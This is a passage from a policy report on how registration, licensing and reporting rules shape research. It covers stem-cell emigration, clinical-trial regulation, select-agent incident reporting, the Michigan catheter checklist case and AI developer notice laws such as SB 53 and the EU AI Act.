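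Addresses on papers are a better guide because they record actual moves. They show a rise in 2003 in moves abroad by American researchers on human embryonic stem cells, but the rise was too uncertain to count as an exodus and soon reversed. After the California vote, more of these researchers moved to California and fewer left the country, since changing states was easier than emigrating for those who wanted more freedom.

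Scientists' stated preferences about where to work are more sensitive to policy. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive rules helped to predict which countries stem-cell scientists preferred, but that China's appeal to American researchers was largely limited to those of Chinese origin. Family and language may determine whether scientists could realistically move to a permissive country.

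### Britain's embryo licences

Britain attracted Pedersen even though it regulated embryo research more tightly than the United States. Since 1990 British law has made it a crime to do research on a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, and has prohibited keeping an embryo for research beyond 14 days. In 2001 Parliament extended the permitted purposes to include research into serious disease, which covered stem cell research. A scientist with a licence knew the work was legal and public money could pay for it. An American scientist needed no federal licence to work on new cell lines, but could not use federal money and had to worry about what the next president or the state legislature would do.

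A British licence raised the burden of compliance (C in the earlier inequality) but lowered the legal risk (R) and made the work easier to fund. For someone like Pedersen, the benefits outweighed the added burden. There is much less evidence that many others made the same choice. Pedersen is the only emigrant Levine names, and Levine reports that most policy analysts thought large-scale migration to Britain unlikely. Publication counts suggested that the United States was falling behind in the field, but they did not show whether emigration was the cause.

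Some scientists left Britain despite its legal certainty. Miodrag Stojkovic, who created the country's first cloned human embryo at Newcastle University, moved to Spain in 2006, partly because he felt that a colleague had taken too much credit for his team's work, according to an article in The Scientist quoted by a reader of California Stem Cell Report. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* mentions British scientists lured to Singapore. It also mentions Australian worries about losing people to the United States, even though the United States was thought to be driving scientists away.

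Britain had the opposite experience with drug trials. The number of academic trials fell sharply when the Directive made authorisation compulsory. The results may have differed because the embryo licence allowed work whose legality would otherwise have been uncertain, while trial authorisation added steps to work that doctors could already do.

### The departures since 2025

Scientists who have left the United States since 2025 have mainly blamed lost funding and visa problems. The government cancelled or froze many research grants in 2025, and in September it imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which universities use to hire foreign researchers. When the journal Nature polled American scientists in March 2025, about three-quarters of the more than 1,600 who answered said they were considering leaving the country. The poll probably overstates how many will leave, because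 people who wanted to leave had more reason to reply and moving is much harder than considering it.

The suspension of gain-of-function projects was a small part of this upheaval. Most of the scientists affected could not have recovered their funding by filling in a form or applying for a licence. In the inequality, the value of staying (V) collapsed while the burden of compliance hardly changed. Visa restrictions also work mainly by keeping people from arriving, so the country can lose researchers without anyone emigrating to avoid a rule.

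### How large a burden moves research

There was no clear exodus of American stem-cell scientists even when they lost access to the main public funder for work on the most promising materials. The loss cut American follow-on research by more than half for two years, and it favoured researchers who had foreign partners or worked at rich universities. A burden that large seems enough to move projects abroad, at least in a small field where other countries are eager to take part.

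It takes less to make a company move a trial abroad, but regulation has not had a consistent effect. The EU Clinical Trials Directive doubled the staff that companies needed for authorisation and delayed the start of a trial by about 70 days. In the three years after it took effect, commercial applications were 12% lower in Britain than in the three years before, but 25% higher in Spain. Both countries were under the same law, so differences in cost, patients and local administration probably mattered more than the Directive.

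None of these burdens was a simple duty to register. Germany comes closest to a test of how registration and licensing differ in their effects, because the Directive replaced its system of notifying authorities with one of asking permission. Sponsors hurried to file under the old system before the change, and notifications surged in the spring and early summer of 2004. Many had found it easier to start a trial early than to start it abroad. Average yearly applications then fell from 1,497 to 1,428, or about 5%. But Germany also changed which trials it counted, which Hartmann estimates could shift the earlier totals by 10% to 20%, so the fall is not reliable evidence that the move from notification to licensing affected the number of German trials.

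## Do mandates lead researchers to report less?

Fear of punishment probably keeps some laboratories quiet, but nobody has shown that registration rules reduce reporting overall. Reports of accidents and losses involving select agents rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010, probably because laboratories learned what they had to report. Known failures to report include forgotten smallpox vials, an infection that a university did not disclose for more than a year, and clinical trials whose results never appeared. There is also some evidence that requiring scientists to register a trial's main question in advance leads them to publish more honest results.

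### What goes unreported

Underreporting covers four failures. An unregistered holding is a pathogen that should be on the register but isn't. A misclassified project is one whose investigator wrongly says that a rule does not cover it. Missing results are findings that a researcher had a duty to disclose but didn't. A concealed incident is an accident, loss or theft that a laboratory knew about and kept from the authority.

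Researchers can fail to report their work without meaning to conceal it. Scientists forget what is in their freezers, and many of those who answered the AAAS survey did not recognise their own work as dual-use. Larger fines will do little to prevent omissions that researchers don't know they are making. *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials* explains that disappointing results can go unpublished because researchers never submit them or because journals are not interested.

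Misclassified projects are the hardest to count because someone has to check the investigator's answer to find one. The audits that the 2026 dual-use policy allows could provide a first estimate of how many there are.

### When concealment pays

A laboratory that has had an accident gains by hiding it when

K > p × F

K is the loss from reporting an accident, including staff time, interrupted experiments, a damaged reputation and any sanction for the accident itself. The chance that the authority finds out anyway is p, and F is the extra penalty for having hidden the accident.

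Suppose the chance of detection is 5% and the penalty is $1 million. The expected penalty is 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000, so concealment is cheaper than reporting if reporting costs more than $50,000. If a report would shut the laboratory for a month at a cost of $80,000, a manager who cares only about money will not report. To change that decision, the authority would have to raise the chance of detection above 8%, raise the penalty above $1.6 million, or reduce the cost of reporting to less than $50,000.

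Real laboratories are more complicated. People may report because they think it is right, or because an exposed worker needs treatment. Reporting also takes at least two decisions, since a scientist must tell the institution's responsible official, who must then tell the government. The scientist may fear losing their job, and the official may fear losing the registration.

Reporting a loss can get a scientist into trouble even when nothing dangerous has happened. Thomas Butler's report of missing plague vials led to his prosecution. The Federal Select Agent Program refers every reported loss to the FBI, according to official figures quoted in Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*. The FBI found no link to a crime in any of the eight losses reported in 2018. The program found that eight of the nine losses reported in 2024 were record-keeping problems, and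 the institution recovered the missing material in the other case. A scientist whose vials don't match the inventory may therefore be tempted to correct the inventory without telling anyone.

### Forgotten stocks and a hidden laboratory

The FBI received an incomplete list of anthrax laboratories in 2001, but this is a poor example of concealment, because laboratories that only stored the bacterium did not yet have to register. Morse explains that the gap mattered to investigators, who particularly wanted to know who had the Ames strain, which had caused all the human cases.

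Even after the 2002 Act, some stocks stayed unregistered because nobody knew about them. On 1 July 2014, an FDA scientist preparing to move laboratories found 327 sealed glass vials in 12 cardboard boxes in a cold room on the NIH campus. Most or all were about 50 to 70 years old. Six were labelled as smallpox virus, and later tests confirmed the contents, according to Bernard in *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*.

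The FDA missed two obvious opportunities to find the vials. FDA (2016) acknowledged that the agency had not fully inventoried its laboratories in 1980, when the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated, or in 2003, when the select agent programme began. Several laboratories shared the cold room, and no single person was responsible for its contents. The penalties for holding smallpox virus are among the harshest in American science, but no one could declare vials they didn't know about.

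After the discovery, the news took about five hours to reach the NIH official responsible for select agents. An FDA manager then carried the boxes to another building by hand, which broke the packaging guidelines. None of this looks like an attempt to hide the vials. The FDA later checked all its storage areas, which held 670,000 vials, and found two more cases of improperly stored select agents, according to RAPS's *FDA Official Testifies on Lab Safety*.

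Institutions fairly often find select agents they are not registered to hold. In *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), CDC counted at least 100 reports of such discoveries since 2003. Many involved samples that people had failed to hand over when they left. Some vials had obsolete names, and some laboratories had stopped using the material decades before the rules existed.

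Those 100 reports came from people who admitted to a violation that can carry civil or criminal penalties. Others may have destroyed what they found and left no record. Tomas Foral's supervisor, for example, told him to destroy the anthrax samples in Connecticut. CDC proposed an explicit requirement to report every discovery on a standard form. HHS's final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, took effect in January 2025. It updated the list of agents but left the other proposals, including the reporting requirement, to a separate action.

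A register is even less use against someone who avoids the authorities altogether. In December 2022, local officials in Reedley, California, found an unauthorised laboratory in a warehouse, by chance according to Lawfare. The CDC identified at least 20 infectious agents there, including HIV, tuberculosis and the deadliest form of malaria, and a freezer was labelled "Ebola". The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, also used the site to package counterfeit medical tests. He apparently kept a similar laboratory running in Las Vegas while in federal custody.

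A jury convicted Zhu on 6 May 2026 (Mid Valley Times, *Reedley biolab operator found guilty on 12 counts of fraud*, 2026). Nine counts were for wire fraud, two were for adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and one was for a false statement to the FDA, but none was for holding pathogens (KTNV, *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*). In August, a judge postponed his sentencing to allow a motion for a new trial (ABC30, *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed*, 2026), and there was another delay in October (KMJ, *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley*, 2026).

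Zhu would not have needed a select agent registration for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, because none of them is a select agent. His case is weak evidence of how ordinary scientists respond to registration, since he was running a fraudulent business. But it does show how long a laboratory can escape notice when the authorities rely on laboratories to identify themselves.

### Accidents in registered laboratories

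Institutions must tell the government within 24 hours if a select agent may have been stolen, lost or released, and send a full form within seven days. A "loss" means that a laboratory can't account for material, and a "release" includes a worker's exposure inside the building as well as an escape from it. CDC officials analysed the reports from 2004 to 2010, and CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013) summarised their findings. Morse gives the breakdown of the 727 reports:

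| Type of report | Number | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0 | |
| Loss | 88 | One confirmed loss, of a valley fever fungus in transit |
| Release | 639 | 11 infections, none fatal and none passed on |

The FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed the missing fungus during processing. It was the only confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers.

Registered laboratories had about 1.6 infections a year for every 10,000 authorised workers, while other research and development facilities had between 15.9 and 22.3 occupational illnesses per 10,000 workers. The lower rate is encouraging, but the figures cover different kinds of illness, and the rate for registered laboratories would also look low if they hid infections.

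Texas A&M University hid the brucellosis case that helped prompt the 2012 amendments. A worker caught the disease in February 2006, but the university did not tell CDC until April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked for its records. CDC then suspended the university's select agent research, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

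An outside group, rather than an inspector, uncovered the case, which suggests that official detection was unlikely. The suspension may also have cost the university more than the fine did. In *Strengthening Security and Oversight at Biological Research Laboratories*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Greenberger (2009) called for a system for promptly reporting every mishap to a single agency so that other laboratories could learn from it.

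CDC later worried that other institutions might not be reporting incidents. Of 275 registered institutions, 201 had reported nothing from 2013 to 2015. The agency asked the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) to find out why, and HHS OIG published the results in *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018).

Some institutions will normally report nothing. Registered institutions filed 74 reports in 2018, and if 275 equally accident-prone institutions filed that many every year, about 45% of them would report nothing in three years. The actual share was 73%, but some institutions have many more laboratories or do riskier work than others, so the difference does not prove concealment.

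HHS OIG surveyed 21 institutions, chosen to include different types and sizes. Fourteen had reported at least one incident since registering, and seven had reported none. The seven averaged three laboratories, compared with nine for the others, and were more likely to work only at lower levels of containment. They said they had had no incidents they needed to report. Inspectors had not cited any of them for failing to report, and HHS OIG found no evidence that any of the 21 was underreporting.

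Of the ten institutions in the survey that named actual or possible obstacles to reporting, eight mentioned fear of negative consequences, the motive that the inequality predicts. Five feared punishment and four feared damage to their reputation, while only three complained of a burdensome process. One institution said the government's attitude seemed to be "guilty first". Another pointed out that the form groups releases with thefts and losses, which makes an ordinary laboratory exposure look like a crime.

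CDC's written policy is milder than these fears suggest. It calls for working with institutions to correct problems before considering heavier sanctions, and reports do not automatically lead to fines. But a laboratory decides whether to report based on what it expects to happen. The survey can't show how often fear prevents reporting, because HHS OIG did not check the answers independently and an institution hiding an accident would have been unlikely to tell a federal inspector.

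### What a rising count means

Reports can increase because laboratories have more accidents or because they report more of them. Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation’s High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007) presented the trend as a rise in accidents. The CDC officials who studied the reports thought the increase to 269 reports in 2010 probably reflected outreach and training, including guidance issued in early 2008.

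Their explanation fits the details better. The number of people with approved access stayed at about 10,000 a year, so a 17-fold rise in accidents would mean that laboratories had become much more dangerous. By 2009, unregistered laboratories were filing slightly more reports than registered ones. Most of the unregistered ones were diagnostic laboratories, which sometimes find a select agent in a patient's sample and may not have known that they had to report an exposure.

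A change in reporting can look like a change in safety, as it did at the Army's infectious disease institute. Recorded incidents in its highest-security laboratories rose almost fivefold, from 0.054% of entries in 2010 to 0.261% in 2011, after the institute started recording pinholes and small tears in the outer layer of gloves. Over the same period, possible exposures in those laboratories fell from three to one.

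A sick worker is harder to hide than a spill, so comparing illnesses with reported releases is a useful check on whether laboratories are reporting less. From 2004 to 2010 there were 11 infections for 639 reported releases, or 1.7%. At that rate, the 193 releases reported in 2018 and the 273 reported in 2024 would together have led to about eight illnesses, but the official count was zero in both years. Laboratories may have become safer or quicker to treat exposed staff, but they are probably also reporting smaller incidents than before.

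A fall in the number of reports can be equally misleading, because it may not mean fewer infections. In 2024 CDC proposed removing three species of *Brucella*, the bacteria that cause brucellosis, from the select agent list. One commenter warned that hospitals would then probably stop reporting exposures, even though *Brucella* was the most common laboratory-acquired infection that clinical laboratories reported.

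### Trial results that never appear

Since 2007, US federal law has required those responsible for many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, usually within a year of collecting the main data. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Of these, 64% had submitted results, but only 41% had done so by the deadline.

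The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021 and had fined nobody by then, so the expected fine for withholding results was very small. Most sponsors had still submitted results, so fines can't have been their only motive. Some of the others may have missed the deadline because they were disorganised, rather than because they wanted to hide a disappointing result.

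Trials that are missing from the register may still appear in a journal. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for the main papers from 84 large trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) and found all but 10. Small trials are easier to abandon quietly, so a higher share of their papers is probably missing.

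### Registering a trial before its results

Researchers can also mislead people by reporting only the results that turned out well. A heart trial might measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes. If a useless drug is tested on ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will. An investigator who chooses the main outcome after seeing the data can present that outcome as the trial's finding.

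Prospective registration makes selective reporting harder because investigators must publicly name their main outcome before they know which outcome will make the drug look good. They therefore have little reason to be dishonest when they register. A laboratory reporting an accident already knows how embarrassing the news is, so it has more reason to hide it.

Kaplan and Irvin tested whether this changed the results of large NHLBI trials. They examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with direct costs above $500,000 a year.

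| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If their investigators had been free to present that measure as the main result, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported success, close to the 57% in the earlier period. The exact share depends on how many of the two trials that succeeded on their main measure were among the 12.

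Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. Newer drugs might have faced tougher comparisons, but about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). Selective publication of successful trials would have made the later results more positive, not less. Industry was involved in 23 of the 25 later trials, which should also have favoured positive findings.

The results still don't prove that registration made scientists more candid. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the effect of registration can't be separated from other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Journals were adopting stricter reporting standards too.

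Total deaths provide a partial check on whether registration explains the fall, because investigators have little freedom to redefine death. Five of the 24 pre-2000 trials that reported total deaths found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later trials. With so few trials, the difference is not statistically significant, but the later treatments may really have been less effective, in which case registration would explain only part of the fall.

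The 8% success rate may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) had a significant main result in favour of the treatment. A stronger test of registration would compare registered and unregistered trials of similar treatments in the same years, but the NHLBI sample does not allow this.

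## What happens to research meant to protect people?

Registration and licensing rules have delayed or ended some research on vaccines, diagnostic tests and patient safety. Some scientists destroyed their microbe collections, others switched to weakened strains, and one university stopped collecting data on a hospital programme that had cut infections by up to two-thirds. But biodefence money paid for a great deal of protective research over the same years, and nobody has shown that the rules disrupt protective research more than the other work they cover. Projects without a sponsor willing to pay for compliance are the most likely to be delayed or ended.

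### Why protective research needs dangerous microbes

Scientists can't ethically infect volunteers with a lethal virus to see whether a vaccine works. The FDA therefore relies on tests in animals that develop much the same disease by the same route of exposure (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012, *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*). Those tests need the live, virulent microbe. Researchers can do some of the earlier work at moderate containment, according to the National Academies, but the most dangerous agents need high or maximum containment.

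Officials are more likely to list a microbe if it has no vaccine or treatment, but listing it may make one harder to develop, as the microbiologists Casadevall and Relman (2010) pointed out. The government seems to have accepted this in the case of soybean rust, a crop disease. It took the fungus responsible off the select agent list partly because research on managing the disease was urgent. Microbiologists have raised similar worries about the 2014 pause and the 2026 funding ban, although officials say vaccine and diagnostic work is still allowed, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

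### Destroyed culture collections

Microbiologists keep collections of strains from patients, animals and soil because old samples can help explain new outbreaks. Large collections of influenza viruses, for example, helped researchers understand the 2009 pandemic strain. Casadevall and Relman cited "anecdotal evidence" that scientists destroyed many collections when the select agent rules took effect. They argued that such losses could hamper vaccine research and make it harder to trace a future attack, because investigators identify a strain by comparing it with known ones.

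Morse replied that nobody knows how many collections disappeared or why, since some may already have been lost for lack of money. The select agent programme also worked hard to find new homes for collections that institutions no longer wanted. He suggested that the cost of maintaining collections under the rules, rather than the rules themselves, may have led to their destruction. But a rule that makes a collection too expensive to keep is still a cause of its loss.

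The rules caused at least some of the destruction. Anne Vidaver, a plant pathologist at the University of Nebraska, studied a bacterium that makes grass poisonous to sheep. When the government listed it, she could not get the money for background checks and other security, so she destroyed her cultures, according to KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011). A secure government laboratory had duplicates, but she knew of colleagues who had destroyed unique samples. Casadevall and another microbiologist, Michael Imperiale, then surveyed microbiologists across the country and documented 13 episodes of destruction. Imperiale acknowledged that the survey could not show how common the practice was.

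The CDC told NPR that it tries to help scientists transfer microbes and has often helped pay for shipping. Casadevall answered that a busy doctor who finds a select agent in a patient has only a few days to transfer or destroy it, and that destroying it is easier.

Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection in response to the scare over the anthrax letters, not a new duty to register. The collection had grown to hundreds of vials since 1928, and the university destroyed it on 11 October 2001 (Iowa State Daily, *Ames anthrax famous, but strain from other state*), two weeks before the PATRIOT Act became law. The letters had drawn national attention to the town of Ames, and state police were guarding the laboratory around the clock (Iowa State Daily, *Officials don't regret destroying their anthrax sample*).

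A researcher could separate the causes by comparing how fast collections of listed and unlisted microbes disappeared at the same institutions after 2002. Lack of money would be the more likely explanation if the rates were the same, and the rules or the fear of anthrax would be more likely if the listed collections disappeared faster.

### Weakened and exempt strains

The select agent rules exempt some weakened strains, which lets scientists do part of the protective work without registering. The best known is the Sterne strain of anthrax, which makes the bacterium's toxins but lacks its capsule, an outer coat that also helps anthrax cause severe disease. Laboratories can use the strain to study how the toxins work and how to block them, but not to study the capsule or to test whether a vaccine protects animals against fully virulent anthrax.

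Casadevall and Relman searched a database of medical papers and found 1,049 entries for anthrax toxin and 171 for the capsule. They described the gap as tenfold, though it is closer to sixfold, and thought regulation was the most likely explanation. If so, the rules held back useful work, because parts of the capsule have shown promise in vaccines. But the counts include papers from before and after the rules, and scientists have other reasons to study the toxins, such as their possible use against cancer. A sharp rise in the ratio of toxin papers to capsule papers after 2002 would be much better evidence of an effect.

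Casadevall and Relman wanted the government to exempt a weakened strain that still has its capsule. But exemptions can be hard to get, because the investigator has to show that the strain is safe enough, and the experiments needed to show this may fall under the select agent rules.

Some researchers keep their select agent projects but use weakened or related microbes for certain experiments. Berger and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to the dangerous version. They also heard that many scientists working on the SARS virus closed their programmes when the government listed it under the 2012 amendments. One, who had already dealt with the paperwork for a different select agent, switched mainly to avoid it. Interest in SARS may have been falling anyway, since the human outbreak had ended in 2003. Before the listing, Casadevall and Relman had warned that the select agent rules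 would make it harder to share samples and recruit laboratories quickly, which they credited with containing that outbreak.

### Delays in high-containment laboratories

A scientist who joins a maximum-containment laboratory may wait a long time before working with a virus. Shurtleff and colleagues estimate that medical and behavioural screening takes one to two months or more, and the background investigation three to 24 months, depending partly on the clearance the institution wants. The scientist must then train under supervision in a pressurised suit. Much of that training would be necessary under any rules, because a torn glove can be fatal.

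Delays can also affect scientists who already have clearance. Researchers often kill a microbe to study it in a less secure laboratory. In 2015, Defense Department laboratories were found to have sent out anthrax samples that might still be alive. The government responded with a rule, in effect from 2017, that required every registered laboratory to prove that its killing methods worked. Berger and colleagues found that the tests cost from about $100,000 for two lower-risk agents to several million dollars for larger programmes, and that the money came out of research budgets.

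Viruses took many months to test, compared with weeks for bacteria. To check for surviving virus, scientists add the treated sample to living cells. The chemicals that kill the virus also poison those cells, so scientists must dilute the sample first, which makes survivors harder to detect. Nearly a year after the rule began, several virus laboratories still had no approved method and could not take their samples out for further experiments. Some of this delay was avoidable, because officials had not made clear what standard they expected and local committees set very strict standards. But the rule was a response to a real danger to people receiving the samples.

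People told Berger and colleagues that a graduate degree involving select agents takes one to two years longer than average. But Patrick Schlievert, who studied toxic shock syndrome at the University of Minnesota, said the paperwork, though time-consuming, was understandable and had made his laboratory better organised, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Bioterror rules spur U tally*.

### The Michigan hospital checklist

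Rules on human subjects can interrupt protective research that involves no dangerous material. Intensive-care patients often receive drugs through a catheter in a large vein, which can let bacteria into the blood. In March 2004 Michigan hospitals began a programme designed by Peter Pronovost's team at Johns Hopkins University to prevent the resulting infections. The steps on its checklist were washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding insertion in the groin where possible and removing catheters that patients no longer needed.

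*An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006) reported the team's results from 103 intensive care units. Within three months the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero. The mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and the team used a statistical model to estimate a reduction of up to 66%.

The study had no control group, and Pronovost acknowledged to American Medical News (2007) that the fall in infections might be explained by greater attention to them rather than by the five steps. Later controlled studies suggested the programme's effect was probably real, according to *Explaining Matching Michigan*. In a randomised trial elsewhere, infections in hospitals using the programme fell faster than the general trend.

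The Johns Hopkins review board had exempted the project from full review. After an anonymous complaint, the Office for Human Research Protections (2007), the federal regulator, ruled that the exemption did not apply because it covered only existing data, and the team had introduced new practices and collected new data. The team had also stated hypotheses, planned to evaluate the effects and called the programme a "study intervention". Johns Hopkins argued that the hospitals were improving quality rather than doing research. The regulator replied that an activity can be both, and that the patients and hospital staff were research subjects, so the rules required their informed consent.

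In its July letter, the Office for Human Research Protections asked only for a plan to correct the violations, although *HHS shuts down Michigan patient safety study* (O'Reilly, 2008) reported that the regulator had ordered the hospitals to stop collecting data. By November, Johns Hopkins had told Pronovost to suspend the project, as the regulator acknowledged in a second letter (Office for Human Research Protections, 2007). The university had reason to be cautious, because the regulator had earlier halted its human research with an order the university called "paralyzing" (California Healthline, *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*).

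The surgeon Atul Gawande wrote in *The New York Times* that Johns Hopkins had to halt the programme in Michigan and its plans to extend it to two other states. The regulator answered that it had never stopped hospitals from using a checklist to improve care, according to Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*. So hospitals could use the checklist without review but needed review to study whether it worked. Pronovost feared that efforts to improve care would be "void of data". But Matt Weinberg, a bioethicist, told O'Reilly that the rules were clear and the researchers had tried to take the easy way out.

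In February 2008 the Office for Human Research Protections told the hospitals that they could resume collecting data without a board's approval, because the checklist was now part of ordinary care and they were no longer doing human-subjects research. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent, and its acting director said the rules "should not have inhibited this activity" (*OHRP Concludes Case Regarding Johns Hopkins University Research on Hospital Infections*, 2008). But The Hospitalist's *BOOST QI Research* noted that officials had not changed their underlying position much, so a similar new study would still need review.

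The halt lasted at least three months. It came after the main results had appeared, so it did not prevent the discovery. It probably caused few infections in Michigan, where the checklist had become standard practice. It may have caused more in hospitals that adopted the checklist later than they otherwise would have, but nobody has measured this. A quick review at the start would have caused far less disruption than the dispute did. Johns Hopkins also began checking its other proposals for federally funded quality-improvement work, to find any that had wrongly avoided review.

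### What biodefence money bought

Biodefence funding grew along with the rules. Shurtleff and colleagues link the worldwide increase in maximum-containment laboratories to a sharp rise in this funding in the 2000s. If the budget for protective research grows fivefold while the cost of each study triples, the number of studies still rises by about two-thirds. Papers on anthrax and Ebola increased after 2002 even though each one cost more, so the increase is compatible with a heavy regulatory burden.

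Vaccine and drug developers largely avoided that burden. Small and medium-sized companies usually pay specialist contractors to test their products against select agents, and Berger and colleagues found that at least one large company had closed some of its laboratories to use contractors too. The contractors charge more to cover their security, and the companies pass the cost on to the government agencies that fund most of this work. Those agencies can therefore fund less testing with the same budget.

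Universities and diagnostic laboratories mostly have to pay for their own security. Maintaining security equipment costs about as much as buying and installing it, so the expense continues after short-term funding ends.

### Does protective work suffer more?

Protective research could shrink under a rule simply because all research does. To show disproportionate harm, a researcher would need to compare it with other work on the same microbes, and then make the same comparison for microbes outside the rules:

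Relative effect = (protective ÷ other change for listed microbes) ÷ (protective ÷ other change for unlisted microbes)

A result below 1 would mean that protective work had fallen behind. In this hypothetical example, the figures are numbers of projects:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, protective | 40 | 60 | × 1.5 |
| Listed, other | 60 | 120 | × 2.0 |
| Unlisted, protective | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
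| Unlisted, other | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |

The relative effect is (1.5 ÷ 2.0) ÷ (1.2 ÷ 1.2) = 0.75. Protective work on the listed microbes grew by 50%, but there was 25% less of it than there would have been if it had kept pace with other work.

A proper test of whether a rule harmed protective research would need grants and papers sorted by purpose, preferably by people who did not know whether each came before or after the rule. It would also need funding totals for each purpose, because extra money for vaccines could hide the rule's harm. Records of rejected and abandoned projects, and of the time between a grant and the first experiment, would show losses that do not appear in published papers. Some studies would be hard to sort, since basic research on how a toxin enters cells may lead to a drug ten years later.

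The evidence so far is mixed. Shurtleff and colleagues report that in maximum-containment laboratories, formal tests of vaccines and drugs compete with basic research for space and staff, and get priority. Delays there may therefore hurt basic research more. Berger and colleagues heard that several universities had hired few or no select agent researchers in recent years but had kept hiring people to study tuberculosis, which needs similar containment but is not a select agent. This suggests that listing a pathogen as a select agent discourages research on it, but not that listing discourages protective research in particular.

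Registration rules seem most likely to do disproportionate harm to veterinary diagnostic laboratories. Their buildings average about 40 years old, and they often work in shared rooms, so nearly all their staff would need clearance. One large laboratory decided against registering partly because it often hires the spouses of foreign students, whose clearance can take a long time. Even unregistered laboratories must document any select agent within seven days of finding it, and some have stopped offering tests for these agents because they fear penalties for mistakes. An outbreak among farm animals could then spread further before anyone identifies it.

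## What must AI developers register, and how have they responded?

As of December 2026, most AI rules in force require developers to publish or report information rather than ask permission. China is the main exception, because a chatbot there usually needs official approval before public release. New York will start registering large AI developers on 1 January 2027. Congress is considering stricter bills but has passed none. Companies have mostly complied with rules that resembled their existing practices, and have lobbied over the stricter proposals.

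| Rule | Type | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Notice | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, largest models | Notice | Models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | In force since August 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration and notice | As in California, but only developers with revenue over $500 million register | In force from January 2027 |
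| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Registration | Sensitive uses such as hiring, at any size | Postponement proposed in 2025 |
| China's AI export rules | Registration, with licensing proposed | Listed AI technologies | Interim duty since October 2026 |
| China's generative AI rules | Permission in practice | Public services that could influence opinion | In force since August 2023 |
| US federal review | Voluntary | Models with advanced hacking abilities | Framework completed in August 2026 |

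### Notice in California and Europe

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and tell the state's emergency services office about any critical safety incident within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and regularly send the office a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The state can't refuse a release, but it can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

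*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting the government check their claims. Illinois has since enacted a broadly similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

SB 53 has no general exemption for universities, and the revenue test would not spare the richest ones. The compute threshold does most of that work. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so reaching the threshold takes

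10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, far more than an ordinary research grant. Under SB 53, sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't trigger a public report.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, so notice may be due while the model is still in training. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can designate smaller models it considers equally capable. Fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach €15 million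 or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act also creates a public database of high-risk systems, which include many AI tools for hiring, education and credit scoring. A company must register itself and the system before selling it. This duty depends on the system's intended use, not on how much computation went into it. The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027. The Act exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research. It also exempts most research and testing done before a product reaches the market.

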